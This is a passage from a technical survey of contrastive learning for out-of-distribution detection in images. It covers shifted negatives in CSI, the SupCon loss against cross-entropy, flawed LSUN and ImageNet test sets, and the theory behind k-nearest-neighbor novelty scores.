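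OOD-ness alone also can't show when an alteration goes too far. Replacing every image with random static would presumably give an OOD-ness near 100%, but the encoder would learn little from such easy negatives. The rule therefore also requires the altered images to remain meaningful, a property that OOD-ness does not measure.

Rotation is poorly suited to textures because a photograph of gravel, for example, looks equally natural at any angle. Tack and colleagues tested this with a collection of textures as ID data and textile images as OOD data. CSI with rotation did worse than plain SimCLR, while CSI with Gaussian noise did better, as the OOD-ness of the two shifts predicted. Tack and colleagues point out that many practical applications use images without a natural upright position, such as photographs of steel surfaces, textiles or land seen from the air.

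### Why an even spread harms one-class detection

In *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*, Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) developed almost the same contrastive term at about the same time, but for a different reason. They started from a problem that SSD also faced with a single class, which is that the loss leaves too little of the sphere empty. In theory, as the number of negatives grows, the embeddings that minimize the loss's denominator spread perfectly evenly over the sphere, so novel images can no longer be detected by distance.

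When rotated copies are added as separate images, the whole collection still spreads out over the sphere, but the upright images get less of it. Real embeddings will not divide the sphere neatly, but if the four rotations split it equally and without overlap, the upright images would fill only a quarter. A novel image could then land in the other three quarters, far from every upright training image.

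To test the argument, Sohn and colleagues measured how far the embeddings were from an even spread, using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples. They compared models trained with and without rotated copies at batch sizes from 32 to 512. The logarithm of this distance, measured on the projection head's output, had a correlation of 0.91 with AUROC when detection used the same output and 0.77 when it used the encoder's output. Without rotated copies, detection from the head's output was only slightly better than guessing at large batch sizes. The correlation is expected if the argument is right, but it doesn't prove that evenness is the cause, because batch size and rotation change more than the spread.

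By the same argument, smaller batches should also help, since fewer negatives put less pressure on the representations to spread out. A batch size of 32 worked best here, although researchers usually recommend large batches for contrastive learning. Batches below 16 did worse, probably because the encoder no longer learned useful features.

Using rotated copies as negatives raised the AUROC of a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training embeddings, from 89.0% to 92.5% on one-class CIFAR-10. The average over five datasets rose from 86.9% to 89.9%. These detectors used neither a rotation classifier nor altered copies of the test images.

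Tack and colleagues regard the rotated copies as stand-ins for novel images. Sohn and colleagues question this with two experiments. In the first, they added mirror images as separate instances. A mirrored photograph of a car is still an ordinary photograph, yet AUROC reached 90.7%. Using both mirror images and 90-degree rotations gave 93.7%, their best result with a single model. In the second, they rotated every CIFAR-10 image by a random angle before training, so that rotated images were part of the ID data. Features from rotation prediction then gave only 60.7%, because a network can't determine how far an image has been rotated without knowing its starting angle. The contrastive method with rotated copies still reached 92.4%.

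So a shift can help without producing anything that counts as novel, which seems to contradict the texture experiment. CSI includes a rotation classifier, which could explain the difference, because textures have no visible orientation for it to predict. The contrastive term could also explain it, because it can use the visible orientation of a randomly turned dog, while gravel has none. Training CSI on textures without the classifier would help distinguish these explanations. On MVTec, a set of manufactured objects and textures with defects, rotated copies raised the contrastive method's average AUROC from 80.2% to 86.5%, so they do not always hurt when textures are involved.

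### From one class to several

CSI's clearest gains are in the one-class setting. Its average AUROC was 89.6% on CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories and 91.6% on ImageNet-30, compared with 79.8% and 85.7% for the best earlier methods. Closely related classes remain difficult. A detector trained on cats had an AUROC of only 67.0% with dogs as the novel class. Results also depend on which class the detector is trained on. A detector trained on cars reached 95.0% on trucks, but one trained on trucks reached 72.3% on cars.

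With all ten CIFAR-10 classes as unlabeled ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, CSI reached 89.2%. SSD, which has no shifted negatives, reached 89.5% with the same type of network in half as many epochs. This fits Sohn and colleagues' account that shifted copies mainly repair a problem of one-class training. But the comparison covers only one pair of datasets, and the two detectors use different scoring functions. On unlabeled ImageNet-30, for which SSD has no published result, CSI did far better than rotation prediction, for example 97.1% against 77.2% with photographs of dog breeds as the novel data.

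For labeled data, CSI uses a supervised contrastive loss, which treats all images of one class as positives for each other. It makes each combination of class and rotation a separate group, giving 40 groups for CIFAR-10, and drops the rotation classifier from the loss. The score is the maximum softmax probability of a linear classifier trained afterwards. With CIFAR-100 as the novel data, the shifts raised AUROC from 88.6% to 90.5%, and classification accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.8%. Averaging over the four rotations of each test image raised AUROC to 92.2% and accuracy to 96.1%, but took four times as much computation per prediction.

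### Resizing artifacts in two test sets

While testing CSI with CIFAR-10 as ID data, Tack and colleagues found that two of the most popular OOD test sets were faulty. The photographs, from LSUN in one set and ImageNet in the other, had been shrunk to CIFAR's size with a broken resizing operation. This left visible noise in the images, so a detector could succeed without recognizing anything in them.

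They demonstrated this with a score that uses no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighboring pixels and measures how far the total is from the training average:

TV(x) = Σ over neighboring pixels i, j of (x_i − x_j)², and s(x) = |TV(x) − average TV of the training images|.

This score alone had an AUROC of 95.7% on the resized LSUN images and 90.5% on the resized ImageNet images. On new versions that Tack and colleagues made with a correct resizing operation, it fell to 44.1% and 52.8%, roughly chance. CSI without labels fell from 97.5% to 90.3% on LSUN and from 97.6% to 93.3% on ImageNet. A detector based on rotation prediction fell further on LSUN, from 89.2% to 77.7%. The new sets also contain different photographs, so resizing artifacts may not account for the whole drop.

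High results on the old versions in other papers are therefore weak evidence that a method can detect new classes. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues left the faulty LSUN set out of OpenOOD, along with a similar set made from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

### Cost and weaker reruns

CSI is slow to train. Each batch of 512 images contains only 128 photographs, so one pass through the data takes four times as many steps as SimCLR needs at the same batch size. Sun and colleagues estimated that training on the full ImageNet would take three months on eight Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics cards, or two years on one, and left CSI out of their ImageNet comparison. Zhang and colleagues also found training CSI on ImageNet infeasible with their computing resources, so neither group's ImageNet comparison shows whether shifted negatives help with 1,000 classes.

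CSI also did worse when Zhang and colleagues trained it again for OpenOOD.

| ID data | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 66.3% | 61.6% |

For comparison, ordinary cross-entropy training gave accuracies of 95.1% and 77.3%. On CIFAR-100, a classifier trained this way, with maximum softmax probability as the score, also detected novel images better than CSI, with AUROCs of 80.3% on near-OOD data and 77.8% on far-OOD data.

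Much of the apparent gap on CIFAR-10 comes from comparing different tests. The well-known 94.3% is a one-class result. The near-OOD figure of 89.5%, an average over CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, is close to what Tack and colleagues reported against CIFAR-100, which was 89.2% without labels and 90.5% with them. Sun and colleagues obtained a better average with labels (AUROC 95.9%, FPR95 24.2%), but their five test sets included no near-OOD data. On the three sets that are also in OpenOOD's far-OOD group (SVHN, Textures and Places365), their run averaged 94.2%, about two points above OpenOOD's far-OOD figure.

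The CIFAR-100 result is harder to explain, partly because the original experiments never used all 100 classes together as ID data. Short training is one possible cause. OpenOOD trains for 100 epochs by default, though Zhang and colleagues used each method's official settings "whenever possible" and do not state the number for CSI. The original CSI trained for 1,000 epochs without labels and 700 with them, and SSD's results on CIFAR-100 depended heavily on the length of training. The accuracy of 61.6% suggests that the network had not learned the classes well.

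The rerun may also have used the version without labels. Its accuracy of 91.2% on CIFAR-10 is closer to the 90.2% of a linear classifier on the label-free encoder than to the 94.8% of the labeled version. If it did, 71.5% would be unsurprising, since label-free SSD did about as badly against CIFAR-10 (69.6%). Rotation is unlikely to be the cause. In the same benchmark, a network that learned to classify images and predict their rotation, with no contrastive loss, reached 88.4% on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100.

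### Shifted negatives since 2025

*Needle in a Haystack* (2026) applies the method of Sohn and colleagues to microscope images, to find rare malignant cells after training only on normal ones. The right shift is less obvious for these images than for photographs of objects. The paper adds images of normal cells, strongly distorted in both shape and appearance, as extra negatives and uses a weight to control how much they count.

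In time series, where rotation has no direct equivalent, researchers often design the alterations by hand for each dataset. *NeuCoReClass AD* (2025) warns that this requires expert knowledge and that the resulting alterations may transfer poorly to other problems. It describes learning the alterations together with the encoder instead. *ProtoX-AD* (2026) uses both approaches. Its hand-made alterations imitate expected anomalies, such as unusually warm or cold temperatures or the pattern of a leak, while its learned ones use no such knowledge. Imitating expected anomalies brings back the bias that Tack and colleagues wanted to avoid by training without OOD examples, since a detector designed for leaks may miss other faults.

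The survey *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2026) distinguishes between training an encoder to ignore an alteration and using the altered data as hard negatives, as CSI does with rotated images. According to the survey, artificial anomalies don't have to resemble real ones, because their purpose is to tighten the boundary around normal data. But it identifies checking whether they are reasonable as a shared bottleneck, and says this check becomes harder when alterations change the data's meaning rather than just its appearance.

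## Contrastive training with class labels

The label-free loss treats photographs of two different dogs as negatives and pushes them apart. Class labels can prevent this. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) introduced SupCon, a loss that treats all images of one class as positives for each other. SSD+ trains its encoder with a loss of this kind and otherwise works like SSD.

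### The SupCon loss

A batch again contains N images with two views each, and u is the normalized output of the projection head. For view i, let P(i) be the set of all other views with the same class label, and |P(i)| their number. The loss for view i is

L_out(i) = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p in P(i)} log [ exp(u_i·u_p / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(u_i·u_k / τ) ].

The denominator is the same as in NT-Xent, a sum over all 2N − 1 other views. SupCon averages such logarithms over all views in P(i), including the partner of view i, whereas NT-Xent uses only the partner's. If no two images in the batch share a label, the two losses are identical.

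In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, each view has about 103 positives. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images, where each image shares its class with only one other on average. Each view has about three positives, so SupCon is much closer to the label-free loss than it is on CIFAR-10.

Khosla and colleagues also tested a form that averages before taking the logarithm:

L_in(i) = −log [ (1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p in P(i)} exp(u_i·u_p / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(u_i·u_k / τ) ].

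A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reached 78.7% accuracy with the loss's sum outside the logarithm and only 67.4% with the sum inside.

A batch of three images helps explain the gap. Suppose view i shows a dog, the second image shows another dog, the third shows a truck, and the temperature τ is 0.5. The last three columns of the table give the pull on view i toward each of the other views. This pull is the other view's weight in the gradient, omitting a common factor of 1/τ, and a negative value means that view i is pushed away.

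| Compared with view i | Cosine | Share of the sum | NT-Xent | SupCon, sum outside | SupCon, sum inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 0.9 | 52.2% | 0.48 | −0.19 | 0.14 |
| Other dog, view 1 | 0.3 | 15.7% | −0.16 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Other dog, view 2 | 0.1 | 10.5% | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Truck, view 1 | 0.2 | 12.9% | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Truck, view 2 | 0.0 | 8.6% | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
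| Loss | | | 0.65 | 1.58 | 1.34 |

NT-Xent pushes the second dog away. With the sum outside, the pull on a positive is 1/|P(i)| minus its share of the sum, so the most distant positive gets the strongest pull. The partner gets a small push because it is much closer than the other positives. With the sum inside, the pull is proportional to the positive's share, so most of it goes to the partner, which is already close, and the loss does little to bring the two dogs together. Khosla and colleagues also attribute the inside form's lower accuracy to its gradient, and they use only the outside form in the rest of their paper.

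But Sehwag and colleagues give the inside form as the loss for SSD+. The choice of form may matter less than the ImageNet result suggests. *Supervision Accelerates Pre-training in Contrastive Semi-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) proposes a loss close to the inside form and reports that it performed about as well as the loss of Khosla and colleagues when combined with SimCLR and small labeled batches. Sun and colleagues follow the settings of Khosla and colleagues, so their SSD+ probably uses the outside form. They also describe SSD+ as fitting one Gaussian per class, whereas Sehwag and colleagues fit a single Gaussian to all the training data because it worked better.

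### The arrangement that minimizes the loss

Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved that the SupCon loss is lowest when the training embeddings of each class shrink to a single point and the class points form a regular simplex, meaning they are all equally far apart and average to zero. Two classes sit at opposite points on the sphere, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.

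The angle between classes follows from these properties. If K points ζ_1, …, ζ_K of length 1 add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine similarity c, then

0 = ‖ζ_1 + … + ζ_K‖² = K + K(K − 1)c, so c = −1/(K − 1).

For ten classes, c is −0.11, which corresponds to an angle of about 96 degrees. For 1,000 classes, c is −0.001, so any two classes are nearly perpendicular.

The proof assumes classes of equal size, an encoder that can place each image anywhere, and enough dimensions to hold the simplex (at least K − 1). It also has to cover all possible batches together, because the best arrangement for a single batch depends on how many images of each class it contains. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves the same collapse for a variant of the loss.

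Graf and colleagues proved that the cross-entropy loss is also lowest when each class is a point and the points form a regular simplex, provided the length of the embeddings has an upper limit. This fits an earlier observation by Papyan and colleagues that the features of each class keep contracting around their mean when training continues after a classifier labels every training image correctly, which is known as neural collapse.

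The optimum therefore gives no reason to expect SupCon features to detect novelty better than cross-entropy features. But real networks don't fully reach it, and Graf and colleagues found that SupCon gets closer. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SupCon's class means were nearer to a simplex, and the training images' features clustered more tightly around those means. They also found that the time needed to fit the training data grew roughly in proportion to the share of random labels with cross-entropy, but much faster with SupCon.

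The theorem describes detectors only loosely. Graf and colleagues left out the projection head, while the usual method applies the loss to the head's 128 outputs and detects novelty with the penultimate features. A simplex in 128 dimensions has at most 129 points, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes cannot form one there. A standard ResNet's penultimate features are also never negative, so no two classes can be more than 90 degrees apart. That rules out an exact simplex, although with 100 or more classes the angle between classes in a simplex is only negligibly larger than 90 degrees.

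### Empty space and lost information

Collapse could make novelty detection easy, because if each class occupies a tiny region of the sphere, a novel image that lands anywhere else is far from all the training images. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022), a paper on improving SupCon, contrasts class collapse with the opposite extreme, in which every class is spread evenly over the sphere. In the one-class setting, label-free training tends toward that extreme, which is why Sohn and colleagues added rotated copies.

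But the theorem covers only training images. An encoder that keeps only the information needed to separate the known classes may place a fox exactly where it places dogs, and no distance score could then detect the fox. Yang, Yu and Desell describe the reverse problem, label blindness, in which the encoder discards the information that distinguishes the classes.

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use points in a plane to illustrate how a classifier can fail to learn features needed for novelty detection. The horizontal coordinate alone separates two known classes, but detecting the novel points also requires the vertical one. Training only to classify does not encourage a network to use the vertical coordinate, and the resulting features gave an AUROC of 67%. Adding a label-free contrastive loss raised this to 100%.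 They designed the example to produce this failure, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

Khosla and colleagues' transfer experiments provide some indirect evidence from real images. They pretrained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on twelve other datasets. The average scores were close, at 84.8% for SimCLR, 84.7% for cross-entropy and 84.3% for SupCon. On the scene dataset SUN397, however, SupCon reached only 58.0%, compared with 63.5% for SimCLR and 63.2% for cross-entropy. This is consistent with SupCon discarding scene information that ImageNet's labels do not require. Fine-tuning can relearn lost features, so the pretrained features may differ more than these scores do.

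### Evidence that labels help

Winkens and colleagues try to get the benefits of both kinds of training by giving their encoder two heads, one trained with cross-entropy to predict the class and one trained with the SimCLR loss. The labels organize the embeddings by class, while the contrastive loss preserves differences between images of the same class. They used CIFAR-10 as ID data and tested each CIFAR-100 class separately as novel data. Adding the contrastive loss improved detection for every class, with the largest gains for classes that resemble the known ones, such as leopards, which look like cats.

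Sehwag and colleagues object that adding two losses requires choosing a weight between them, which may need tuning for each dataset. SupCon avoids this by using the labels in the contrastive loss itself. The table compares the resulting detector, SSD+, with label-free SSD and a network trained with cross-entropy. All three use Mahalanobis distance as the score.

| ID data | OOD data | SSD | SSD+ | Cross-entropy |
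|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6% | 93.4% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 97.6% | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 94.9% | 98.2% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 82.9% | 81.2% | 98.8% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.8% | 92.4% | 84.0% |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 98.7% | 96.9% | 95.7% |

Labels improved detection on all four CIFAR-10 tests in the full comparison and on three of the four CIFAR-100 tests. On STL-10 they made three results worse and left the fourth unchanged. STL-10 has only 500 labeled images per class, perhaps too few for SupCon to learn class features that carry over to new images.

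Sehwag and colleagues also report that SSD+ beats the method of Winkens and colleagues, with an average AUROC of 92.4% against 91.6% over four pairs of CIFAR and SVHN datasets. This lead depends on using a different score for one pair, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The 78.3% reported for that pair comes from the softmax probabilities of a small classifier trained on the SSD+ features. Mahalanobis distance gives 72.1% according to the main text and 71.0% according to the appendix, and either figure would lower the average to about 91%, slightly below that of Winkens and colleagues. However, Winkens and colleagues used a network four times as wide.

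Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, compared the losses more evenly. They trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs with each of cross-entropy, SupCon and MoCo. MoCo is a label-free contrastive method that takes its negatives from a store of earlier embeddings. They then scored new images on each network with Mahalanobis distance, using a separate covariance matrix for each class, and with kernel density estimation (KDE), which uses no labels. KDE places a small bump around every training embedding and adds up the bumps' heights at the new image's embedding.

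| Score | ID data | OOD data | Cross-entropy | MoCo | SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.5% | 78.4% | 90.2% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.1% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.1% | 61.4% | 74.6% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 85.8% | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| KDE | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.3% | 57.6% | 88.2% |
| KDE | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.0% | 57.4% | 96.2% |
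| KDE | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.6% | 56.9% | 73.6% |
| KDE | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 85.3% | 56.7% | 82.8% |

With Mahalanobis distance, MoCo is competitive when the novel images are house numbers but far behind when they are similar objects. Keshtmand and colleagues attribute this to how little the classes stand out in MoCo's embeddings. They fitted one Gaussian to each class and one to the whole dataset, then added up the divergences between the class Gaussians and the dataset Gaussian. For CIFAR-10, the total was 44 with MoCo and 194 with SupCon.

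The comparison probably exaggerates the value of labels, because label-free training can do much better than MoCo did here. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, SSD scored 12 points higher than MoCo. SSD's longer training and higher temperature probably helped (Keshtmand and colleagues used a temperature of 0.07).

Keshtmand and colleagues also measured how the variance of the training embeddings is spread across directions. MoCo always had the flattest spectrum, meaning the most directions with substantial variance. SupCon's spectrum was flatter than cross-entropy's on every dataset except CIFAR-100. They conclude that having many such directions helps Mahalanobis distance, which can use the class labels to find the relevant ones, but hurts KDE, which cannot.

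The evidence for this explanation is mixed. SupCon beat cross-entropy on three of the five CIFAR-100 tests with Mahalanobis distance, even though its spectrum was less flat. The flatness of the spectrum also depends on variation both between and within classes. If 100 classes each collapsed to a single point, and those points formed a simplex, the embeddings would still vary equally in 99 directions. A flat spectrum therefore does not prove that an encoder has kept information beyond the class.

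### SupCon against cross-entropy

The best-known evidence for SupCon over cross-entropy comes from Sun and colleagues, who applied the same nearest-neighbor score to networks trained with each loss. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, SupCon lowered the average FPR95 from 29.2% to 11.1%. With ImageNet as ID data, SupCon lowered the average from 54.7% to 38.5%, although FPR95 on Textures rose from 10.9% to 15.6%. Sun and colleagues attribute the overall improvement to SupCon's more compact and more clearly separated classes.

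However, the SupCon network also trained for longer on CIFAR-10, for 500 epochs compared with 100 for the cross-entropy network. This could affect detection directly, because neural collapse continues long after a network has fitted its training data. A cross-entropy network would probably also have more compact classes after 500 epochs than after 100.

On ImageNet, a model trained with SupCon for 700 epochs reached 79.1% accuracy, compared with 75.1% for cross-entropy. Most of that gap probably comes from a weak cross-entropy baseline. When Khosla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each loss and the same kind of data augmentation, SupCon reached 78.7% and cross-entropy 77.6%. More epochs alone would not have closed the gap, since extending cross-entropy training to 1,400 epochs lowered its accuracy to 77.0%. Sun and colleagues' results do not show how much of the improvement in detection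 is due to the loss.

Contrastive training has a smaller and less consistent advantage when the networks compared are trained for the same time. Sehwag and colleagues trained each network for 500 epochs, and SSD+ beat cross-entropy on 11 of 12 tests when both used Mahalanobis distance as the score. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, SSD+ led by almost 16 points with Mahalanobis distance but by only 0.3 with softmax probabilities.

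The results of Keshtmand and colleagues also depend on the score. Across their 16 dataset pairs, which include handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, SupCon had the higher AUROC on 14 with Mahalanobis distance but only five with KDE. When each network is evaluated with its better-performing score, SupCon leads by one to two points on three of the four pairs in the table and trails by three points on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. The KDE result is relevant to nearest-neighbor detection because KDE and nearest-neighbor scores both ignore labels and depend mainly on nearby training embeddings.

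Tack and colleagues' ImageNet-30 experiments also give reason for doubt. With maximum softmax probability as the score, SupCon without shifted negatives did worse than cross-entropy on five of eight test sets.

In *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning* (2024), Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry report a much larger advantage for SupCon. They trained networks for 300 epochs with each loss and used a score based on whether an image and its nearest neighbors have typical Mahalanobis distances in every direction. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, SupCon reached 75.5% and cross-entropy 46.0%, which is worse than guessing. The same researchers had obtained 73.1% from cross-entropy features with plain Mahalanobis distance, so the low result reflects the new score more than the features. With Tiny ImageNet as ID data, SupCon did better on only three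 of five test sets.

Recent work has not settled which loss is better. Vapsi, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *Hypercone Assisted Contour Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a SupCon network for 500 epochs and an otherwise identical cross-entropy network. Their detector surrounds each class with cones that start at the class mean, each with its own distance limit. They report the best results so far on CIFAR-100 with SupCon, and competitive results with cross-entropy. These rankings compare detectors on the same network, so they do not compare the losses. Vapsi and colleagues used ID test images to set the distance limits, which may favor their detector.

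A SupCon encoder has no classifier, which makes fair comparisons difficult. For this reason, *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), which also trains SupCon for 500 epochs, leaves out every detector that needs logits. That excludes maximum softmax probability, the score with which SupCon has shown little or no advantage. Training a linear layer on the finished encoder, as Khosla and colleagues did to measure accuracy, would make the comparison possible.

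In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) tested four losses with a ResNet-18 under OpenOOD's standard conditions: cross-entropy, the triplet loss, a loss based on class prototypes and one based on ranking. Cross-entropy gave the most consistent AUROC on near-OOD and far-OOD data. They did not test SupCon, but Khosla and colleagues show that the triplet loss is a special case of the contrastive loss with one positive and one negative. Each loss had its own novelty score, so part of the difference may again come from the scores.

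## The k-nearest-neighbor distance as a novelty score

Sun and colleagues keep all the training embeddings and measure the distance from a new image's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbor among them, whereas SSD summarizes the training embeddings in a mean and a covariance matrix. They call the method KNN when the encoder is trained with cross-entropy and KNN+ when it is trained with SupCon.

### The algorithm

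The method has five steps:

1. Run all n training images through the encoder, divide each penultimate feature by its length, and store the results.
2. Turn the new image into a normalized embedding z in the same way.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from z to every stored embedding.
4. Sort the distances from smallest to largest and take the k-th one, r_k(z).
5. Accept the image as ID if −r_k(z) ≥ λ, and flag it as novel otherwise.

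The minus sign gives familiar images the higher scores. Dividing by the length matters a great deal, since detection is far worse without it.

As in SSD, the threshold λ depends only on ID data. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) describe one way to set it. They compute the distance from each stored embedding to its own k-th nearest neighbor and choose the value that the desired share of these distances does not exceed. An embedding must not count as its own neighbor, because that distance is always zero. Training images also tend to lie closer together than new images of the same classes, so a threshold based on them can be too strict. Using held-out ID images avoids this problem. In Rainey and colleagues' experiments on radar images, a threshold meant to flag 1% of ID images flagged between 1.0% and 1.7%.

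As an example, suppose k is 2 and six training embeddings lie on a circle, the unit sphere in two dimensions, at 0, 5, 10, 90, 95 and 100 degrees, like two compact classes. The straight-line distance between two points separated by an angle θ is 2 sin(θ/2).

| Test point | Nearest training point | Second nearest | Distance r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7° | 5° (2° away) | 10° (3° away) | 2 sin 1.5° ≈ 0.05 |
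| 45° | 10° (35° away) | 5° (40° away) | 2 sin 20° ≈ 0.68 |

The training points at 5 and 95 degrees are 0.09 from their second-nearest neighbors, and the other four are 0.17 from theirs. Setting λ to −0.18 accepts all six training points and the test point at 7 degrees, and flags the test point at 45 degrees, which lies between the two classes.

### From distance to density

A short distance to the k-th neighbor means that the training data are dense around z. To turn the distance into a density, consider the part of the sphere within a small distance r of z. Its area is about c·r^(m−1), where m is the number of coordinates in an embedding and c is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because the surface of a sphere has one dimension fewer than the space around it. If r is the distance to the k-th neighbor, this area contains k of the n training embeddings. Dividing the share k/n by the area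 gives the estimated ID density:

p̂_in(z) = k / (c n r_k^(m−1)).

On the circle, m is 2 and c is also 2, because the arc extends to both sides of z. The estimated density is 2/(2 × 6 × 0.052) ≈ 3.2 at 7 degrees and 0.24 at 45 degrees. Points spread evenly around the circle would have a density of 0.16 everywhere.

*Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) uses k − 1 instead of k in the numerator. This makes the estimate correct on average where the density is locally constant, and the difference hardly matters when k is large.

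For fixed k, n and m, the estimated density always falls as the distance rises, so ranking images by either one gives the same order and therefore the same AUROC and FPR95. The density values themselves are not believable for a large embedding. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 coordinates, so a 1% longer distance lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 700 million.

### The optimality theorem

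Sun and colleagues use the density estimate to argue that their detector matches an optimal classifier. Their Theorem 6.1 concerns test data in which a share ε of the images is novel. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image with embedding z is ID is

P(ID | z) = (1 − ε) p_in(z) / [(1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z)].

The optimal, or Bayes, classifier accepts the image if this probability is at least some chosen level β. The designer can't compute it without p_out, the density of novel images. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that novel images are equally likely to appear anywhere the ID density is low, and never appear where it is high:

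p_out(z) = c₀ if p_in(z) < c₁, and 0 otherwise.

The theorem replaces the true densities with estimates. It sets the estimated density of novel images to a constant ĉ₀ wherever p̂_in is below a cutoff t, and to 0 elsewhere. The cutoff is

t = β ε ĉ₀ / [(1 − β)(1 − ε)].

With a matching distance threshold, the neighbor rule then accepts exactly those images whose estimated probability of being ID is at least β. The proof takes three steps:

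1. Inserting the formula for p̂_in into p̂_in ≥ t and solving for the distance gives r_k ≤ [k/(c n t)]^(1/(m−1)). If −λ is the right-hand side, accepting by distance is the same as accepting when p̂_in ≥ t.
2. If p̂_in ≥ t, the estimated density of novel images is 0. The estimated probability of being ID is then 1, which is at least β.
3. If p̂_in < t, the estimated density of novel images is ĉ₀. The estimated probability of being ID is then below β, because t is the density at which it would equal β.

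For example, if half the images are novel and β is one half, the cutoff t equals ĉ₀. Just below the cutoff, the estimated probability is slightly under 50%, and at the cutoff it jumps to 100%.

The equivalence follows by algebra because the same cutoff defines both the detector and the estimated density of novel images. The proof does not depend on the accuracy of p̂_in. If p̂_in were a random number assigned to each image, steps 2 and 3 would still hold, and a detector that accepted images with numbers of at least t would be "optimal" in the same sense.

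If novel images are spread evenly over the low-density region, P(ID | z) depends only on the true ID density, and the best detector thresholds that density. But novel images usually come from particular classes, whose embeddings cluster. If many of them are foxes that land near the dogs, the best detector has to be stricter near the dogs than elsewhere.

The assumption can't literally hold for a standard ResNet. Its penultimate features are never negative, so every image, novel or not, maps to the part of the sphere where all coordinates are zero or positive. With 2,048 coordinates, that part is 1/2^2048 of the surface. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets only approximate novel data that could appear anywhere.

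### How accurate the density estimate is

The theorem would tell us more if the estimated ID density were close to the true one. For this, Sun and colleagues rely on a convergence rate from Zhao and Lai, according to which the expected error shrinks at least as fast as

(k/n)^(1/d) + 1/√k,

where d is the dimension of the space containing the data, here m − 1. The first term reflects the size of the neighborhood: the average density around z can differ from the density at z itself. The second is random error from counting only k points. On ImageNet, n is about 1.28 million and k is 1,000, so the second term is only 0.03. The first depends heavily on the dimension.

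| Dimension d | (k/n)^(1/d) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.87 |
| 2,047 | 0.997 |

The first term starts at 1 when k equals n, so at the full dimension of the sphere, 1.28 million images have barely reduced it. The bound then gives no reason to trust the estimate. The bound could be informative if the embeddings have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that they vary in only a few independent directions around any point. Supervised training may well produce such embeddings, because it pulls the embeddings of each class closer together. But even in ten dimensions, reducing the first term to 0.1 with k at 1,000 would take ten trillion images.

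The conditions for the rate also fit novelty detection poorly. Zhao and Lai prove it for data in a bounded region where the density never falls below some positive constant. Their bound for a single point has a third term, the probability that the neighborhood extends beyond the region's edge. Averaged over the region, this term shrinks as fast as the others, but it can stay large near the edge. Sun and colleagues omit it from their bound for single embeddings, although the difficult cases for a detector are often near the edge.

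Zhao and Lai show that if the density instead fades gradually toward zero, as in a Gaussian, the estimate is unreliable in the tails. The neighborhood there has to be large to contain k points, so its average density can be very different from the density at its center.

A detector doesn't need accurate densities, however, as long as novel images have longer neighbor distances than ID images. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, study the distances directly. They allow some anomalies in the training data, but with clean data and no sampling error, their argument comes down to two inequalities. Suppose that the region within distance r of an ID embedding contains at least a share a·r^b of the ID data, where b is the intrinsic dimension and a is larger in denser regions. The k-th neighbor of that embedding is then at most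 (k/(a n))^(1/b) away. If every novel embedding is at least η away from all ID embeddings, its k-th neighbor is at least η away too. The distances therefore separate the two groups perfectly if

(k/(a n))^(1/b) < η.

ID images in sparse regions have a small a and may violate this condition, so the detector wrongly flags ordinary images near the edge of the ID data. The required gap also depends on the dimension. With a = 1, b = 10 and the ImageNet values of k and n, it is 0.49, which is large on a sphere where perpendicular embeddings are only 1.41 apart. The guarantee also requires that novel and ID embeddings never overlap, which is doubtful for near-OOD images.

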